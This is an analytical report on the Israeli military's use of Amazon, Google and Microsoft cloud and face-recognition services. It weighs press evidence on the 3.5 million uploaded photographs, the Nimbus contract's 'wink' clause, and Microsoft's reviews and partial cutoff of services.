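A face recognition system compares new pictures with a reference collection of photographs of people already identified by name. The uploaded photographs may have been that reference collection, and identity cards would be the obvious source. About 5.5 million Palestinians live in Gaza and the West Bank, and somewhat more than three million are old enough to carry a card, so 3.5 million photographs would be close to one for each of them. This is only a guess from the numbers, and the army could equally have uploaded several pictures of fewer people.

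The army evidently sent the photos to Amazon because Amazon had software that could search them, not because the army was short of storage. At 100 kilobytes each, 3.5 million identity photos would take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. This is good support for Dembinsky's ranking of the companies' AI above their storage. According to The Jerusalem Post, though, the documents suggest the army was using Amazon both for face recognition experiments and for a broader effort to move military data to AWS.

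It is not known whether the project went into regular use. The Jerusalem Post says the army reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages and suspected terrorists, but that could have been a trial. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest of Haaretz's coverage, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. According to Bureau of AI, the documents also don't establish that Rekognition determined any particular arrest or detention. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that face recognition led the army to wrongly detain civilians, but Hürriyet describes the technology in that report as Israeli, so those errors should not count against Rekognition.

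Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, and the army declined to discuss services related to operational needs. In the replies quoted by the press, neither Amazon nor the army denied the upload. The army's spokesperson said in August 2024 that classified information stayed on the army's own networks, but by then the photographs had been at Amazon for months. The army may not have considered identity photos classified.

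The coverage in Israel, Turkey and elsewhere all goes back to the one Guardian article, so it should count as one piece of evidence.

### How far this confirms the Amazon claims

The upload confirms an important part of the 2024 report, that the army stored personal data about a large share of the Palestinian population on Amazon's servers. It does not confirm the particular system Abraham described, because his sources spoke of a Military Intelligence database that officers searched for information "on everyone" in Gaza, while the photographs came from a department that keeps population records.

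The Guardian comes closer to confirming +972's report with its wider finding that Israel moved sensitive intelligence to Amazon under Nimbus. NEWSru.co.il adds that the transfers were large and gradual. The Jerusalem Post attributes the transfers to documents and military sources together, so it is hard to tell how much of the intelligence material the documents cover. The claims about the two screens and the "orders from Amazon" still depend on the officers who made them.

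Later evidence supports less strongly the claim that Amazon was an especially close partner. In the January 2025 records, Microsoft had a "footprint in all major military infrastructures" and handled "sensitive workloads" that no other cloud company did. In 2023 Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years from its partnership with Unit 8200, whose leaders hoped to increase their data on Azure tenfold. Amazon may have been catching up, but these records indicate that the army had not replaced Microsoft.

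Rolling Stone seems to have used both companies. The January 2025 records indicate that Azure maintained its system, and the photographs went to Amazon in early 2024. The department could have been moving from one to the other, or it could have wanted Rekognition for just one project. The Guardian also alleged that soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices, which would suggest a close relationship, but Amazon denied this and said customers visited only for routine meetings. The claim that the relationship was "particularly close" therefore still rests on the judgement of three intelligence sources.

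The claim that the army used AWS data before air strikes has gained the least support. In August 2025 three intelligence sources said officers had used Unit 8200's cloud store to plan lethal strikes in Gaza, but that store was on Microsoft's Azure. Their testimony makes the Amazon claim easier to believe, as does Microsoft's later confirmation of the central point of the investigation that reported it. No published document connects data on AWS to a particular strike, and the only people known to have described such use are the sources Abraham interviewed in 2024.

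## What can the companies see, refuse or stop?

When the Guardian asked Amazon about the 3.5 million photographs, the company replied that it had no "visibility" into customers' workloads, meaning the programs and data they run in its cloud. The reply is plausible in the sense that cloud companies do not normally open their customers' files, but they can learn a good deal about a customer without doing so.

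### What a provider knows

A cloud company charges by use, so it has to measure use. It also has contracts, correspondence and requests for technical help.

| What the customer uses | What the company ordinarily knows | What it ordinarily does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The account, the data centre, the volume | The files |
| Rented servers | Their number, type and hours of use | The programs and data on them |
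| AI services | Which service, and how many requests | The pictures, recordings or text |
| Software on the customer's own servers | Licences sold, support given | Almost everything else |

Customers can prevent the company from reading their stored files by encrypting them with keys it does not hold. This does not work for AI services such as Amazon's Rekognition, which has to decode a picture before it can look for a face. Amazon's software therefore processes the content, even if no employee sees it.

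Usage measurements can reveal what a customer does with a service without anyone reading the customer's messages. The leaked Microsoft records, for example, show how much of the army's AI use was translation.

Amazon might have learned less about the photographs from its bills. Its list price for this kind of face analysis is around a tenth of a cent per picture, so analyzing 3.5 million would cost a few thousand dollars, which nobody would notice in the accounts of a customer this large.

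According to The Jerusalem Post, though, the army department told Amazon directly about the upload and what it was for. If so, somebody at Amazon knew the customer, the service and the purpose without being able to see the pictures. Amazon did not deny this in its statement. Its spokesperson had said nearly the same thing about a different story a year earlier, so the wording was not specific to this case.

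It is unclear who at Amazon received the notice, or whether it reached anyone who could have objected. The Guardian did not reproduce the documents in its article, as ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot check the wording.

### What Nimbus lets them refuse

If Amazon had objected, its contract would have made it hard to act. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the Nimbus contract. The Guardian's account is by Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders*, and The Wire republished +972's. They describe these terms:

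- Israel may use any service in any way that Israeli law permits, as long as it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology.
- It may put "any content data they wish" on the cloud, and an Israeli official said that included military and intelligence data.
- The companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if their policies change or they find that Israel has broken their terms of service.
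- A company that does so anyway faces financial penalties and a lawsuit.

Both companies' standard policies forbid customers from violating other people's legal rights or causing "serious harm". According to an Israeli government memo written several months after the contract was signed, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their standard terms to it. Their willingness to do so was reportedly one reason they won the contract over Microsoft.

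Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees, shareholders or European courts might push the companies into cutting Israel off. They worried about that at least two years before the war.

Google disputes this picture. It has long said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and in October 2025 it said that nothing had changed. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The Intercept had earlier reported that an "adjusted" set of policies governs Nimbus. Both accounts might therefore be true, if the policies Google refers to are ones it changed for this customer. Amazon said only that it respects its customers' privacy and does not discuss customers without their consent.

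The Finance Ministry would not discuss the terms, but said that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

The companies run the servers, so they could turn them off despite the contract and pay the penalties. The published accounts do not give the size of those penalties. Spread over the initial seven years, the $1.2 billion contract is worth about $170 million a year between two companies, while AWS alone takes in more than $100 billion a year. Amazon could afford the penalties unless they are many times the value of the contract. The companies are probably deterred more by what other governments would think of a supplier that cut off one of them.

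### The "wink"

The contract also covers foreign courts. The leaked documents show that Israeli officials were still worried about them, although Kushnir had said that data centres in Israel freed security agencies from that worry. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make an American cloud company hand over data wherever it is stored. They can also forbid the company to tell the customer.

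Israel's answer was a coded payment, which the contract calls "special compensation":

1. A foreign authority obtains Israeli data from Google or Amazon and bars the company from disclosing this.
2. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company pays Israel a sum in shekels that matches the country's dialling code, filled out with zeros to four digits. The United States (+1) is 1,000 shekels and Italy (+39) is 3,900.
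3. If the company concludes that the gag order forbids even this, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), which tells Israel that something has happened but not where.

The code gives Israel little detail, because Canada and the United States share +1 and a payment doesn't show which data a company handed over or why. A payment would still be enough to warn Israel that a foreign investigation had begun.

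Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that the payments could breach the duty to keep a subpoena secret. Other experts thought the scheme might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law, which would leave the companies to choose which obligation to break.

Google said it was "categorically wrong" that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality requirements. That appears to conflict with the contract, which requires such a process, unless Amazon never set it up or does not think the payments count as one. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent such a payment. The Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law "baseless".

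### Microsoft looks twice

Microsoft was not part of Nimbus, so its ordinary terms of service still applied to the army. In a statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its first review had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents.

In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. Microsoft may therefore have been unable to see how the army used some of the air-gapped systems it bought. Biesecker and colleagues reported that Microsoft did not publish the outside firm's findings or say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military.

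Microsoft also disclosed that after 7 October it had given Israel emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. So it could judge particular uses when the customer had to ask first, which customers of ordinary cloud services don't have to do.

The report about Unit 8200's store of phone calls came out on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. By then, senior executives were concerned that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew during the first review, according to a Guardian extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

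The second review took about six weeks to produce a result. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled some services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said the reviewers had never opened the ministry's content and had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

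Much of that evidence must have been in Microsoft's files in May. The difference in August was that journalists had identified the customer, the country and the kind of data. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments. This weakens Amazon's argument, because Microsoft had no more right than Amazon to read its customers' files and still found enough evidence to act.

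Microsoft did not find out everything. In his email, Smith did not say that the calls were on Azure. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites unnamed sources for the stronger claim that Microsoft had told Israel that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms.

### What Microsoft cut, and where the data went

Microsoft disabled some Defense Ministry subscriptions, including storage and AI services that supported the Unit 8200 project. It was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war. The ministry still buys Microsoft software, engineering help, Azure and AI services such as translation, and Microsoft still works on Israel's cyber defence.

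By then much of the data had probably gone. Davies and Abraham report that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on AWS. Amazon did not answer when asked whether it knew of the plan, and nobody has published evidence that the calls arrived. Amazon had reportedly given up by contract the power to enforce its terms, which the company previously storing the calls still had.

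The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, from October 2026, describes filings in the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, collected 50 recordings of calls and gave six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative wrote that Israel had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the services that held them. The defence wants to stop the authentication of the six recordings.

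Earlier reports said that Unit 8200 expected the block and made extra backups. It may have saved only part of the material, or have copies that it cannot present to a court as originals. The filing also suggests that the block affected more than one agency.

It is also useful evidence about the store itself. The army had denied that Microsoft was working with it to store or process data, yet an Israeli agency reportedly told the FBI that intercepted calls were on Microsoft's cloud. But the recordings concern one suspect, so little can be inferred from them about how many other people's calls were stored there.

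Microsoft's inquiries continued into 2026. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left suddenly that May after a team from abroad examined the branch's work with the Defense Ministry, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. The team's concerns included whether the branch had reported reliably to headquarters. Microsoft said only that he was stepping down after four years.

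Microsoft closed the matter with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026) reported in early June. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic policy reviews, better guidance for staff and more ways to report concerns, including anonymously. It also promised to review how it manages security clearances in some countries. That may be the most relevant step, because employees with a foreign government's clearance may know things they cannot legally tell head office.

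The Decoder objected that nobody had examined the contents of the military data and that the report did not mention the departures in Israel. The first objection is fair but hard to meet, because a cloud company that opened one government's files because of a newspaper article would alarm its other customers, including hospitals and human rights groups.

### Should they have this power?

Soon after +972's 2024 investigation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that a company should not be liable merely because its general-purpose technology is misused. But it said companies should not knowingly supply specific services that facilitate abuses, or "willfully blind themselves" to how customers use their products. By that standard, renting out disk space is easier to defend than supplying face recognition to an army that has told the company how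 it wants to use the technology.

In *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024), a letter to Amazon's general counsel, EFF asked what due diligence the company had done to look for risks to people's rights, both before signing the contract and while it ran. EFF also asked which agencies had access to which services, whether confidentiality terms stopped Amazon from disclosing this, and whether Amazon denied what Israeli officers had said in public. EFF said it would publish the letter if Amazon did not reply by 1 November 2024, and the letter is now public.

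No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft workers, demands an end to all the company's work with the Israeli military, according to Democracy Now! Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft fired after a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, dismissed the May 2025 statement as a "PR stunt". The group also wanted Microsoft to publish the full investigative report, a demand that the discovery in August made look justified.

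In the companies' defence, they sell much the same services to other militaries. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A rule against selling cloud services to armies would therefore apply far beyond Israel, and few of the companies' critics in government would accept it. This defence is weaker against EFF, which judges a sale by how the customer uses the service, so sales to NATO countries do not address objections to mass surveillance in Gaza.

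Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, saw something new in Microsoft's position. She told Biesecker and colleagues that it was like a tank manufacturer telling a country it could use its tanks only for certain purposes.

In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler warns that a compliance officer abroad can now disable Israeli intelligence systems, and that command systems, airport face recognition and air-raid alerts could be next. She argues that Nimbus does not solve this because Google's and Amazon's acceptable use rules still bind the customer, even if the servers are in Israel.

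The leaked contract contradicts her last point. Her article calls for "ironclad contractual guarantees", which Israel had apparently obtained in 2021. Her argument about physical control is stronger, because a contract lets Israel claim damages after a shutdown but does not keep a system running during one. Her examples also claim more than the evidence supports. Dembinsky said the main combat applications ran on the army's own servers, and Microsoft disabled only selected services for one project.

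### What the army did next

In the December 2025 reorganisation that closed Lotem, the army moved Mamram and the software units Matzpen and Shahar into a new AI division, according to Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions*. Fabian reports in *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* that the division is responsible for big data, AI and cloud computing across the military. Dembinsky moved to head a new division for communications and electronic warfare.

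The new division wants to train its language models in one place, for data security and because training is expensive. The army had already tripled its stock of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, since the day before the war. Globes reports that the army also doubled the electricity it uses for AI, with "nearly 4 additional megawatts". Four megawatts would run about 3,000 processors, if each needs a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. That is enough to adapt and run good models, but commercial AI data centres can use a hundred times as much power.

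The army will therefore keep renting cloud servers. Under the division's policy, Google's and Amazon's servers in Israel get more of the work, and suppliers outside Nimbus, such as Microsoft and Oracle, get less. The Defense Ministry was already moving work from Azure to the Nimbus companies in 2024, and Microsoft's withdrawal in September 2025 gave it another reason to continue.

The division also plans to spread its systems among suppliers and make extensive use of open-source software, so that it can switch if a supplier lets it down. Nobody can remotely disable an open-source model that the army has copied to its own machines. The army still needs machines to run the model on, though, and a preference for two American companies gives it only limited independence, because the same American court order or sanctions could apply to both.

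Some of the alternatives are Israeli. In August 2026 the Defense Ministry placed a 14.9 million shekel order with Jeen for what The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract* calls a "sovereign AI platform" for intelligence and operations. Jeen's main product can run entirely offline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Technologies deepens footprint in defense sector*. The order is worth less than half a percent of the Nimbus contract. Three months later Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, was still warning about reliance on foreign AI companies and calling for independent data centres.

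Project Sirius, the planned air-gapped cloud, was supposed to solve part of this problem, but its current state is unclear. Neither Globes nor Fabian mentions it when describing the reorganisation, and no contract for it appears to be public. An air gap would make a remote shutdown much harder. But if the big providers build Sirius, as security sources expected in 2024, the army will still need them for updates, repairs and new hardware.
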